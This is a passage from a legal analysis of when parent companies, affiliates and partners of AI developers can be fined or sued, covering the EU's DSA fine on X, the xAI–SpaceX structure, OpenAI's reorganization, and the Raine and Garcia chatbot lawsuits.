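*EU AI Act unpacked #11*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, describes fines under the act in general as depending on worldwide group turnover. That is probably the better prediction, since EU courts give a law's purpose a lot of weight and *ILVA* reflects their concern that fines should deter. Even so, a provider facing a maximum fine 600 times higher than it expected could fairly complain that the legislature should have made this clear.

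The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which governs the procedure for these fines, does not settle whose turnover counts. It regulates access to models, hearings and time limits, but has no rule on turnover, groups or parents. The AI Act allowed the Commission to adopt only procedural rules on this subject, so the Commission might not have been able to settle the question.

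Even if the group's turnover counts toward the fine, the Commission can collect no more than the laboratory's own assets unless the parent owes the fine too. To collect from the parent, the Commission would have to treat the parent as part of the provider, as it did when it fined Elon Musk's social network X.

### The Digital Services Act decision on X

On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. It was the first fine under the act. The Commission did not publish its decision, but *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee released it at the end of January.

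The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) fined X for three violations: €45 million for paid blue checkmarks that misled users about which accounts it had verified, €35 million for an archive of advertisements that was unreliable and hard to search, and €40 million for obstructing researchers who wanted access to public data.

In July 2024 the Commission had provisionally identified the provider of X as Musk and all the companies he controlled, including SpaceX, the tunnel builder The Boring Company, the neurotechnology company Neuralink and X.AI. It called them the "Musk Group", although no company of that name exists. X objected that only its Irish company, now called X Internet Unlimited Company, provided the service in the EU. The other businesses worked in unrelated markets, and X argued that under *Sumal* they should not be liable for an infringement with no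 link to their own activities. It also pointed out that the DSA imposes duties on "providers", not "undertakings".

The Commission's final list was shorter, naming only X Internet, two of the companies above it (X Holdings and X.AI Holdings) and Musk. It left out SpaceX, Neuralink and The Boring Company, without explaining why in its discussion of the provider. But it rejected the argument from *Sumal*, because that case concerned a subsidiary's liability for its parent's infringement. The Commission maintained that a parent can be liable for its subsidiary's infringement without any such link between their activities.

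The Commission relied on the presumption from *Akzo Nobel* to include X.AI Holdings, because X.AI Holdings owned all of X Holdings, which owned X Internet through other companies. X had told the Commission in May 2025 that X Internet would have exclusive authority over the service in the EU, but this did not change the result.

Musk did not own all the shares, so the Commission relied on evidence of his control. X Internet had acknowledged that he ultimately controlled X Holdings. He himself had announced changes to the checkmarks in November 2022, and one of his posts in February 2023 suggested that he was personally involved in ending the free data access that researchers had relied on.

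The Commission made X Internet, X Holdings, X.AI Holdings and Musk jointly and severally liable for all three fines, so it can demand the full €120 million from Musk personally. This power is most useful against those with assets in the EU, where national authorities can enforce the decision.

The group's turnover did not affect the size of the fines. The DSA limits the fine for each violation to 6% of the provider's worldwide turnover, and defines turnover by reference to an undertaking. The Commission concluded that it should count the turnover of the whole economic unit under Musk's control. It requested that figure, but X supplied only the turnover of X Holdings, which is omitted from the published decision. The three fines together were below 6% of even that smaller amount, so X Holdings must have had turnover of at least €2 billion in 2024.

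Bloomberg's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) reported that the fine on X was not based on the revenue of Musk's wider group of businesses, so the Commission never had to decide whether SpaceX's sales could raise the maximum fine. SpaceX has since bought X.AI Holdings, so SpaceX would be harder to leave out of a similar case now.

The Commission would find it harder to reach the same result under the AI Act. The DSA does not define "provider", which allowed the Commission to interpret the word in light of the DSA's purpose. The AI Act defines it as a person or body, and has no definition of turnover that refers to undertakings. The Commission could argue that "other body" in the AI Act's definition is broad enough to include a corporate group. Its guidelines already accept that a consortium can be a provider, and a consortium is not necessarily a legal person.

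### The appeals

Musk and the three companies have challenged the decision at the EU's General Court, whose judgments can be appealed to the Court of Justice. Brandstätter and Crofts (2026) report in *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court* that the court registered three cases on February 16, 2026. Musk and X.AI Holdings each brought one, and X Internet and X Holdings jointly brought the third.

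*X.AI Holdings v Commission* (2026), the official notice of the company's case on EUR-Lex, lists eight grounds. The company argues that the DSA does not allow the Commission to treat a whole group as the provider, and that the Commission did not prove that Musk and the companies form one economic unit. It also argues that holding it liable for another company's conduct, without any misuse of the corporate form, violates its property rights and the presumption of innocence. The company also says the Commission did not lawfully notify it of the objections before fining it.

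X.AI Holdings' best argument may be about timing. The violations began on August 28, 2023, and lasted at least 27 months, but X.AI Holdings became X's owner on March 28, 2025, so it owned X for only about eight of those months. It complains that the Commission fined it for a period before it was incorporated. In competition cases, a parent is normally liable only for the time when it controlled the subsidiary. The General Court could therefore reduce the amount X.AI Holdings owes while still accepting that a group can be a provider.

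The notice appeared on May 4, 2026. The General Court often takes several years to decide challenges to large fines. In the meantime, the decision required X and its owners to either pay provisionally or provide a financial guarantee. Tech Policy Press' *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* criticized the Commission for not disclosing whether X had done either.

### Fining companies that did nothing

X.AI Holdings' complaint reflects the main objection to group fines, that they punish companies that did nothing wrong. The Court of Justice answered this objection in *Akzo Nobel* by treating the whole undertaking, including the parent, as the offender. The court therefore does not regard a fine on the parent as punishment for someone else's offense, even if the parent took no part in it.

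This answer will not persuade anyone who thinks each company should be responsible only for itself. The presumption of decisive influence also requires the parent to prove that it did not use its power, which parents rarely manage. But the Commission must properly explain why it rejects a parent's evidence that its subsidiary was independent. In *Elf Aquitaine v Commission* (2011), the Court of Justice annulled a €45 million fine on a parent because the Commission had not done so.

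Investors can be liable too. The Commission made Goldman Sachs jointly liable for a €37 million fine on the cable maker Prysmian, which the bank's private equity funds had owned. Goldman Sachs argued that it was only a financial investor, but in 2021 the Court of Justice upheld the fine and ruled that the presumption also applies to an investor that holds all the voting rights but not all the shares. Cloudco, with 27% of Devco and no control of its board, would be much safer.

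The practical case for fining a parent is stronger than the case for fining a sister company, because a parent that wholly owns a subsidiary usually meets Shavell's two conditions, assets at stake and control over the offender. A sister company may have the money but usually cannot make the offender behave better. Neuralink, for example, has no obvious say in how X labels its accounts. The Commission's final list fits this distinction, because it included only X Internet, companies above it and the man who controlled them.

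Counting a sister company's revenue toward the maximum fine is less severe than making the sister company pay, because the sister company does not owe the fine. Counting its revenue can still hurt it indirectly if the common owner takes money from it to pay a larger fine.

### AI Act enforcement in late 2026

The Commission gained the power to fine model providers on August 2, 2026. The procedural rules took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Providers of models already on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply. A group could therefore face a fine over a model it released in 2026 while it still had time to bring an older one into compliance.

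Under the procedural rules, the Commission can request access to a model's weights and hosting infrastructure. It can also order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market. The provider must ensure that technical restrictions do not seriously impede an evaluation. As with outside assessments under the FRONTIER Act, the rules do not require a parent company to help unless it is itself a provider.

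Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. If the Commission wants Holdco to pay as well, it would be wise to send Holdco the findings. Otherwise Holdco could make the same complaint about notice that X.AI Holdings is now making.

The Commission took almost two years to fine X after it opened proceedings in December 2023. At that pace, a case opened in August 2026 would lead to a fine in the middle of 2028. The Commission normally has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine. Each formal step in its investigation restarts that period, up to ten years in total plus any time the case spends in court. A provider is therefore unlikely to escape a fine through delay alone. The General Court may have ruled on X's challenge by the time the Commission has to choose which companies in an AI group to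 fine.

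## xAI, X and SpaceX

Elon Musk's AI developer, xAI, came under the same holding company as the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought that holding company in February 2026. xAI remained a separate subsidiary, so SpaceX does not owe xAI's debts merely because it owns xAI. The group is a real counterpart to Holdco and Devco, and plaintiffs are already suing several companies within it.

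### Two mergers

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. X.AI Corp., the original AI company, began operations in March 2023. X.AI Holdings Corp. acquired both businesses on March 28, 2025, and became a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX on February 2, 2026. Each merger was an exchange of shares, according to SpaceX's June 2026 prospectus. The SpaceX deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI acquisition means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026), but no investment bank gave an opinion on whether the price was fair.

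These are the main companies in the group that matter here:

| Company | Owner | Part in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Space Exploration Technologies Corp. (SpaceX) | Public shareholders and Musk, who expected to have about 82% of the votes after the June 2026 listing | Parent company, with rocket and satellite businesses |
| X.AI Holdings LLC (formerly Corp.) | SpaceX | Holding company for the AI business and X |
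| X.AI Corp. | X.AI Holdings | Defendant in lawsuits over Grok and the gas turbines |
| X Holdings Corp. | X.AI Holdings | Holding company for the social network |
| CTC | X.AI Holdings, directly or indirectly | Leases AI hardware |
| MZX Tech LLC | X.AI Corp. | Defendant in the turbine lawsuit |
| Anysphere | SpaceX | Makes the coding assistant Cursor |

In its accounts, SpaceX groups the Grok models with X and the data centers in an "AI segment". The segment is an accounting category, so plaintiffs cannot sue it. Plaintiffs in two cases over sexualized images made with Grok sued two subsidiaries, X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC, which suggests that one of them trains Grok. If so, that company is at least two levels below SpaceX's shareholders in the chain of ownership.

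### Why xAI remained a separate company

In March 2026, TaxProf Blog described the SpaceX deal as a reverse triangular merger, but warned that all information about the structure was indirect or speculative. In this kind of merger, the buyer creates an empty subsidiary, which merges into the target company. The target survives under its new owner and keeps its own contracts and debts. SpaceX's prospectus later confirmed that xAI had become a wholly owned subsidiary.

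Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the deal, who said its structure avoided the repayment of billions of dollars in debt and gave shareholders a tax advantage. Loan contracts often let lenders demand early repayment if the borrower merges into another company. Reuters added that the structure protected SpaceX from "any legal liability" arising from xAI.

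SpaceX could still be liable for its own conduct, under a guarantee it signed, or if a court pierced the corporate veil. The European Commission had already made X.AI Holdings and Musk jointly liable for X's fine without finding that anyone had abused the corporate form.

The structure does not show that Musk wanted to avoid paying victims. *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger* (Berg, 2026) reported that his stated reason for the merger was to launch data centers into space. Triangular mergers are common, and the tax and debt advantages would explain this one even if nobody had thought about lawsuits. Under SB 1047's clause on corporate formalities, California would have needed evidence of purpose, such as an internal memo about keeping SpaceX's money away from people harmed by Grok.

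Some critics have worried about the opposite, that SpaceX would spend too much of its money on xAI. IFR, a financial news service, said the biggest risk was that Musk would destroy value in SpaceX by burdening it with xAI's development costs. SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the prospectus omitted the departure of xAI's co-founders, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

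### Debts and lawsuits

After the merger, one xAI investor told IFR that SpaceX could use money from its planned stock market listing to pay down xAI's debts. The listing raised $75 billion in June. Repayment would help xAI's lenders, but it would not give someone injured by Grok a claim on SpaceX. In March, SpaceX had itself taken out a bridge loan, which is a short-term loan until longer-term finance is available. Those lenders can demand payment from the parent company under their contract with it.

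Some of the AI hardware is held by CTC, a company further down the group. CTC leased it in October 2025 from Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. SpaceX accounts for the deal as a loan and records about $4.5 billion of debt for it. This accounting does not determine who would own the equipment if CTC went bankrupt, so xAI's creditors cannot assume that they could seize every computer xAI uses.

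Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether xAI could pay a large judgment. SpaceX's prospectus gives no separate financial statements for xAI or X. It reports that the companies had a combined $24.7 billion in cash at the end of 2025, but a plaintiff who wins against X.AI Corp. can collect only from X.AI Corp. xAI's $250 billion valuation gives SpaceX a strong reason to rescue it, but only if xAI keeps its value after an accident.

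Plaintiffs suing over Grok's images have named different companies in the group. The first lawsuit, a proposed class action filed on January 23, 2026, ten days before the SpaceX merger, named X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC. A similar case in March named the same two companies. On March 24 the city of Baltimore sued both, along with X Corp. and SpaceX, under the city's consumer protection ordinances. SpaceX had owned xAI for only seven weeks by then, so Baltimore may have trouble proving that SpaceX itself did anything wrong. All the defendants intend to fight the claims.

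At the end of 2025, the group had set aside $530 million for probable losses in all types of litigation. The figure in its first quarterly report was $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). A company also reduces its reserve when it pays a claim, so a lower figure does not necessarily mean that the risk has fallen. A reserve in the group's accounts also does not oblige SpaceX to pay on a subsidiary's behalf.

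SpaceX, xAI's parent, has warned investors that official inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery linked to xAI could expose it to lawsuits, liability and the loss of access to some markets (The Star, *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery*, 2026). Securities law requires companies to disclose such risks, so the warning is not an admission that SpaceX is liable.

### Cursor

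In April 2026, SpaceX announced that it had the right either to buy Cursor or to pay $10 billion to work with it (Associated Press, 2026, *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion*). It chose to buy, and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, became a wholly owned SpaceX subsidiary on August 14 (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*).

The two businesses began working together before the purchase closed. By June, Cursor employees had been working in xAI's offices for weeks, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Their first joint model, Grok 4.5, came out in July.

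SpaceX announced that it was training a new model with Cursor. Taken literally, this would make the parent a frontier developer if the model passed California's computing threshold. But SpaceX's prospectus uses the name "SpaceX" for the parent and all its consolidated subsidiaries, which makes it harder to identify the developer from the announcement. Records of which company initiated the training and whose computers ran it would be better evidence.

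The purchase may also give the group a second developer. Cursor expects to use SpaceX's chips to build stronger models, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). If Anysphere trains a frontier model, it will have its own duties under SB 53. If it only builds products on Grok, it will resemble Saleco, taking in revenue from a model it did not train.

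### Was xAI already affiliated with SpaceX?

Companies under common control are affiliates under SB 53, so whether xAI, X and SpaceX were affiliates before their mergers depends on Musk's power over each. SpaceX told investors that Musk had held a majority of the votes in all three companies throughout the years covered by its accounts. Accounting rules do not determine the meaning of a California statute, but a majority of the votes satisfies even a narrow definition of control. The three companies were therefore almost certainly affiliates before either merger, and Musk was an affiliate of each.

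The table applies the test at four dates. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, so the first row is hypothetical.

| Date | xAI's affiliates | Why they are affiliates | Why xAI passes $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | X and SpaceX | Musk controls all three | Affiliates' revenue |
| January 2026 | X and SpaceX | X has the same holding company, and Musk controls SpaceX | X's revenue is probably enough |
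| After February 2, 2026 | X and SpaceX | SpaceX owns both xAI and X | Group revenue |
| After August 14, 2026 | X, SpaceX and Anysphere | SpaceX owns the others | Group revenue |

The outcome in the first row would have depended on Musk's personal control. *Why SpaceX acquired xAI* (Asplund 2026) estimates xAI's 2024 revenue at about $100 million, a fifth of the threshold. SpaceX's restated accounts show $14 billion for the three businesses together. If the law had counted only affiliates linked by ownership, xAI would have been an ordinary frontier developer until it came under the same holding company as X.

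Asplund estimated that xAI and X had combined annualized revenue of $3.8 billion by the end of 2025. Their actual revenue for the calendar year was probably lower, but the estimate is far enough above the threshold that xAI would almost certainly have counted as large without SpaceX. Neither the SpaceX merger nor the Cursor purchase changed its status.

Tesla is a harder case. Musk is its chief executive, and SpaceX's group bought $506 million of Tesla's Megapack batteries in 2025, but SpaceX did not include Tesla among the companies under his majority control. In July 2025, Musk wrote, "If it was up to me, Tesla would have invested in xAI long ago", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk’s xAI Under Fire In Memphis Over Gas Emissions* (2025). That is some evidence that he could not simply direct Tesla, though a court using a practical test of control would consider much more evidence.

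### The group's safety documents

xAI made the group's main safety commitments before SpaceX owned it. It joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by developers, at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In July 2025 it signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. It published its own risk management framework the following month.

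In SpaceX's prospectus, "xAI" means X.AI Holdings and its subsidiaries, so the name alone does not identify which company must keep these promises. SB 53 makes the developer itself responsible for the framework, and the developer here is probably X.AI Corp. or X.AI LLC.

The prospectus discusses SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as laws that may affect the whole group, and describes SpaceX's board as overseeing the group's main risks. Such general oversight would not make SpaceX responsible for xAI's framework. A regulator would learn more from a document showing who can stop a Grok release and whether that person works for SpaceX or xAI.

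### Gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI uses gas turbines to power its Colossus data centers around Memphis, Tennessee. At the first site it ran as many as 35 turbines that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, said lacked permits. It later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. The NAACP and a local group appealed against the county's approval in July 2025. xAI replied that it was following all local and federal rules, and called the appeal "politically driven".

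The current lawsuit concerns a power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, which supplies Colossus 2. On April 14, 2026, the NAACP sued X.AI Corp. and its subsidiary MZX Tech, alleging that they built and run the plant without the permits the federal Clean Air Act requires (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, 2026). The NAACP did not sue SpaceX, which had bought xAI ten weeks earlier.

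It is less clear which company owns the site. SpaceX told investors that "we own our own data centers and the associated power infrastructure", but "we" again refers to the whole group. The NAACP's case depends on who built and operated the turbines, so ownership of the land is not essential to it.

The companies had no air permits for the temporary turbines because Mississippi's environmental regulator had told them they did not need any. The turbines stood on trailers, and the regulator considered them mobile and temporary. According to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026), the regulator normally lets such equipment run for up to 12 months, but it gave some of the turbines five more months because the permanent ones, which have permits, were late. The regulator maintains that the temporary turbines comply with state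 rules. According to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*, critics reply that the federal Environmental Protection Agency rejected the "mobile" argument in January.

In its complaint, the NAACP counted at least 27 turbines at the plant and estimated that they could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. By October the plant had 69 turbines, and the NAACP's estimate had risen to more than 5,000 tons. Scaling the first estimate to 69 turbines gives about 4,300 tons, so the additional turbines probably explain most of the increase. The court has not yet ruled on either estimate.

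The US Department of Justice entered the case in June on xAI's side. It argued that the data center was vital to national security because the military uses a version of Grok, and that the government could end a private lawsuit under the Clean Air Act. On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the department take part but refused to dismiss the case. She ruled that Congress meant to let people sue even when the authorities chose not to enforce the act.

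On October 30 she also rejected the companies' motion to dismiss. They had argued that the turbines were exempt because they were mobile, that the NAACP had no standing to sue, and that private lawsuits of this kind are unconstitutional. The ruling removes the exemption the companies had relied on, but it does not yet hold them liable. At the end of October the NAACP was still awaiting a decision on its request for a preliminary injunction, which could stop the turbines before trial. The company had announced in August that it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger permitted plant, which could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026).

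The defendants are SpaceX's subsidiaries X.AI Corp. and MZX Tech, not SpaceX itself. There is some evidence that the wider group is involved. SpaceX's prospectus disclosed an investment of nearly $3 billion in gas turbines, according to Gizmodo's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Nearly $3 Billion Investment in Gas Turbines*, and SpaceX has begun making turbine blades. But the *Bestfoods* operator test requires a parent to manage a plant's emissions, not just pay for equipment or supply parts. The NAACP would have a better claim against SpaceX if the parent's own staff had decided to run the turbines without permits. It does not need SpaceX as a defendant to stop the pollution, because an injunction against the two subsidiaries could shut the turbines down. The parent's money would matter only if the court imposed penalties that the subsidiaries could not pay.

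## Lawsuits that name more than the developer: OpenAI and Character.AI

People suing OpenAI over ChatGPT have usually named several of its companies and alleged a different role for each. In a Florida case over a chatbot made by Character.AI, a mother also sued Google, although Google did not own the developer. None of these cases appears to have ended in a judgment against an affiliate or partner of the developer, but the plaintiffs have tried several ways of bringing such companies into court.

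### OpenAI's structure since October 2025

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. When it reorganized in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group at the time, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

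The Foundation controls Group despite its minority stake. Its special class of shares gives it the sole power to appoint Group's directors, and it can replace them at any time. The two are therefore affiliates under any definition of control that includes power over the board.

Microsoft's slightly larger stake gives it no such power, but its contracts may give it influence. Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (OpenAI, 2025, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*). Commercial ties on this scale could matter under bank law's test of control, but a court hearing an injury claim would not presume control from them.

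OpenAI also has many operating companies. In its April 2025 answer to a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI (2025) listed at least eight companies among the defendants, including OpenAI OpCo, OpenAI Global and OpenAI Holdings. Plaintiffs disagree about what happened to these companies in the reorganization. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) describes OpenAI Group as the former OpenAI OpCo, while the Florida Attorney General, who sued in June 2026, lists the two as separate companies.

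The difference could affect who pays for older injuries. If OpCo became Group, Group still owes whatever OpCo owed. If OpCo is still a separate subsidiary, a plaintiff needs another legal basis for holding Group liable for what OpCo did before Group existed.

### Who controls safety decisions

The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities and could have challenged the reorganization in court. They agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted the conditions set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

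On safety and security questions, Group's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the Foundation and can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. California also required a contract giving the committee an effective right to approve Group's actions on safety. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but attends Group's board meetings only as an observer. A second Foundation director also had to be off Group's board within a year.

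Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025) because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had opposed the reorganization, considered the committee's power to stop a release one of two "silver linings". The other was the rule that directors consider only the mission.

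These powers could expose the Foundation to claims for its own conduct. Under *Bestfoods*, courts presume that people with posts at both companies act for the subsidiary. This presumption would help the Foundation defend against claims over most decisions, because almost all its directors initially sat on Group's board too. It applies poorly to the committee, because the committee belongs to the Foundation and its chair has no seat on Group's board. If the committee carelessly approved a dangerous model, a victim could argue that the Foundation itself had been negligent.

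A successful claim of this kind would put the Foundation's other assets at risk, not just its stake in Group. The California agreement does not settle whether such a claim would succeed, because it expressly leaves both sides' rights in other litigation unchanged.

### The OpenAI defendants

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August, alleging that OpenAI had rushed out an unsafe model, GPT-4o. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* (2025) names three OpenAI companies, the chief executive Sam Altman, and up to ten employees and ten investors whose identities the family did not yet know.

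The table compares it with Madison Askins's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), which names six OpenAI companies. Askins survived the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University and alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it.

| Defendant | Role alleged by the Raines | Role alleged by Askins |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation (formerly OpenAI, Inc.) | Oversees the group and sets its safety mission | Same, and sets business objectives |
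| OpenAI Group PBC | Not a defendant | Builds and sells ChatGPT, and is the successor to earlier companies |
| OpenAI OpCo | Built and sold GPT-4o | Ran research, development and daily operations |
| OpenAI Holdings | Owns the technology and profits from it | Same |
| OpenAI Global | Not a defendant | Received outside investment and took part in running ChatGPT |
| OAI International (formerly OpenAI, LLC) | Not a defendant | Controlled product development and research |
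| Sam Altman | Sped up the release and bypassed safety procedures | Directed or approved the main decisions |
| Unidentified employees | Cut short safety testing or overrode calls for delay | Not defendants |
| Unidentified investors | Pressed for an early release | Not defendants |

The Raines' claim against OpCo is the most conventional, because OpCo allegedly built and sold the product. The claim against Holdings is less certain, because the complaint describes Holdings as the owner of the technology but attributes no decision about GPT-4o to it. The Raines sued the investors for allegedly pushing for an early release, as providing money alone would not make them liable.

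Askins calls Group a successor because Group did not exist until October 2025, six months after the shooting. It could not have made the earlier decisions unless it is one of the older companies in a new legal form.

OpenAI denies causing Adam Raine's death, blaming his misuse of ChatGPT and citing terms of service that prohibit users from seeking advice about self-harm (Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). This defense would apply equally to every OpenAI company, so it does not help identify which one was responsible. No reported ruling in *Raine* appears to have decided which defendants belong in the case.

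In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 similar lawsuits and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

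Some plaintiffs have also sued Microsoft. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o's release knowing that safety testing had been cut short. This claim concerns Microsoft's own conduct, so it does not depend on whether Microsoft controls OpenAI.

### Google and Character.AI

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* went further on who can be a defendant. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked on chatbots at Google, left in 2021, and founded Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI app. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became deeply attached to characters on the app and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet.

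In August 2024, Google made a license-and-hire deal with Character Technologies. It reportedly paid about $2.7 billion, received a nonexclusive license to the company's technology, and rehired both founders and some of their researchers. Futurism reported that Shazeer, one of the founders, became a vice president at Google DeepMind and one of the leaders of its Gemini models. Character Technologies remained a separate company.

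The buyer in such a deal does not own the start-up, so someone injured by the start-up's product has no parent company to pursue through veil piercing. The injured person might argue that the deal was really a merger, which can make a buyer responsible for a seller's debts, but that argument is harder to make if the start-up keeps operating and the buyer receives only a nonexclusive license.

The deal came roughly six months after Sewell's death, so it could not have caused the death. Garcia therefore relied on Google's earlier conduct, and two of her theories are especially relevant to other AI partnerships.

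Garcia's first theory was that Google had supplied a component of a defective product. The maker of a non-defective component is not usually liable for defects in the finished product, but it can be liable if it was substantially involved in integrating the component and the integration caused the defect. Google argued that Garcia had not identified any Google component in the app or shown that Google had helped integrate one. The court let the claim proceed because she alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design (Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* (2025)).

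Garcia's other theory was that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. She had to show that Google actually knew of the company's wrongdoing and gave it substantial help. The court inferred knowledge from concerns Google allegedly had about the technology before the founders left. It treated Google's cloud services as possible assistance, according to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog.

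### What the May 2025 ruling decided

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she dismissed only the claims for intentional infliction of emotional distress. A Google spokesperson replied that Google and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that Google had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it.

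On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would justify a remedy. Judge Conway therefore did not decide whether Google had supplied a defective component or known that the app was dangerous. According to Eric Goldman's blog, evidence might have changed the result later, for example by showing that Google believed Character Technologies had dealt with the earlier concerns.

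The ruling still helped Garcia because it let her lawyers keep seeking Google's documents and testimony and gave Google a reason to settle. A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately (FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*). Other courts can adopt Judge Conway's reasoning but do not have to follow it.

Judge Conway also dismissed the claims against Alphabet, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025). Garcia's lawyers had already told the court that they wanted to drop Alphabet while keeping the right to sue it again, so the court did not decide whether Alphabet, as Google's parent, could be liable for Google's conduct.

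In January 2026, the parties disclosed that they had agreed to settle. They did not publish the terms, so outsiders do not know how much Google contributed, if anything. No jury considered whether Google had supplied a component or helped Character Technologies do wrong.

### Four ways to reach another company

The lawsuits against OpenAI and Google mostly avoid the alter ego test. The table compares it with the alternatives, using Devco as the developer.

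| Route | What the plaintiff must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Common ownership | The owner and Devco are not really separate, and respecting the separation would be unjust | Ownership alone is not enough |
| Own conduct | The company's own wrongful act or decision helped cause the harm | The evidence is often in internal records |
| Supply of a component | The component was defective, or the supplier helped build it into a defective product | Computing power and general software may not count |
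| Assistance | The company knew of Devco's wrongdoing and substantially helped | Ordinary business services are usually not enough |

Suppose Cloudco, Devco's minority investor, provides only servers. Servers do not fit easily within the component theory. A claim that Cloudco assisted Devco would require more than proof that Devco used those servers. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social media companies were not accomplices to a terrorist attack merely because the terrorists' organization had used their ordinary services. That case concerned a federal antiterrorism law, but the Court drew on general principles of aiding and abetting.

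Cloudco would face a greater risk of a component claim if its engineers adapted a Cloudco model for Devco, and a greater risk of a claim for its own negligence if its executives approved a release after reading alarming test results.

Under Florida law, each defendant in a negligence or product liability case normally pays only for its own share of the fault. Google, even if found liable, would therefore not have had to cover any of Character Technologies' share that Character Technologies could not pay.

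California's rule is more generous to victims. If a jury awards $1 million for financial losses and $9 million for the loss of a child's companionship, and finds one OpenAI company 5% at fault for negligence, that company can owe the full $1 million plus 5% of the $9 million, or $1.45 million in total. But if the claim is for strict product liability, each company in the product's chain of distribution can owe the full $10 million. This gives plaintiffs a strong reason to argue that ChatGPT is a product and that several OpenAI companies helped supply it.

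### Rulings in 2026

*AI Litigation Risks Are Expanding To Affiliated Cos* (Ross, Kerschner and Forman, 2026) describes the risk of AI lawsuits as spreading beyond developers. Courts have so far allowed some claims against other companies to proceed, but they have not settled when an affiliate or partner is liable.

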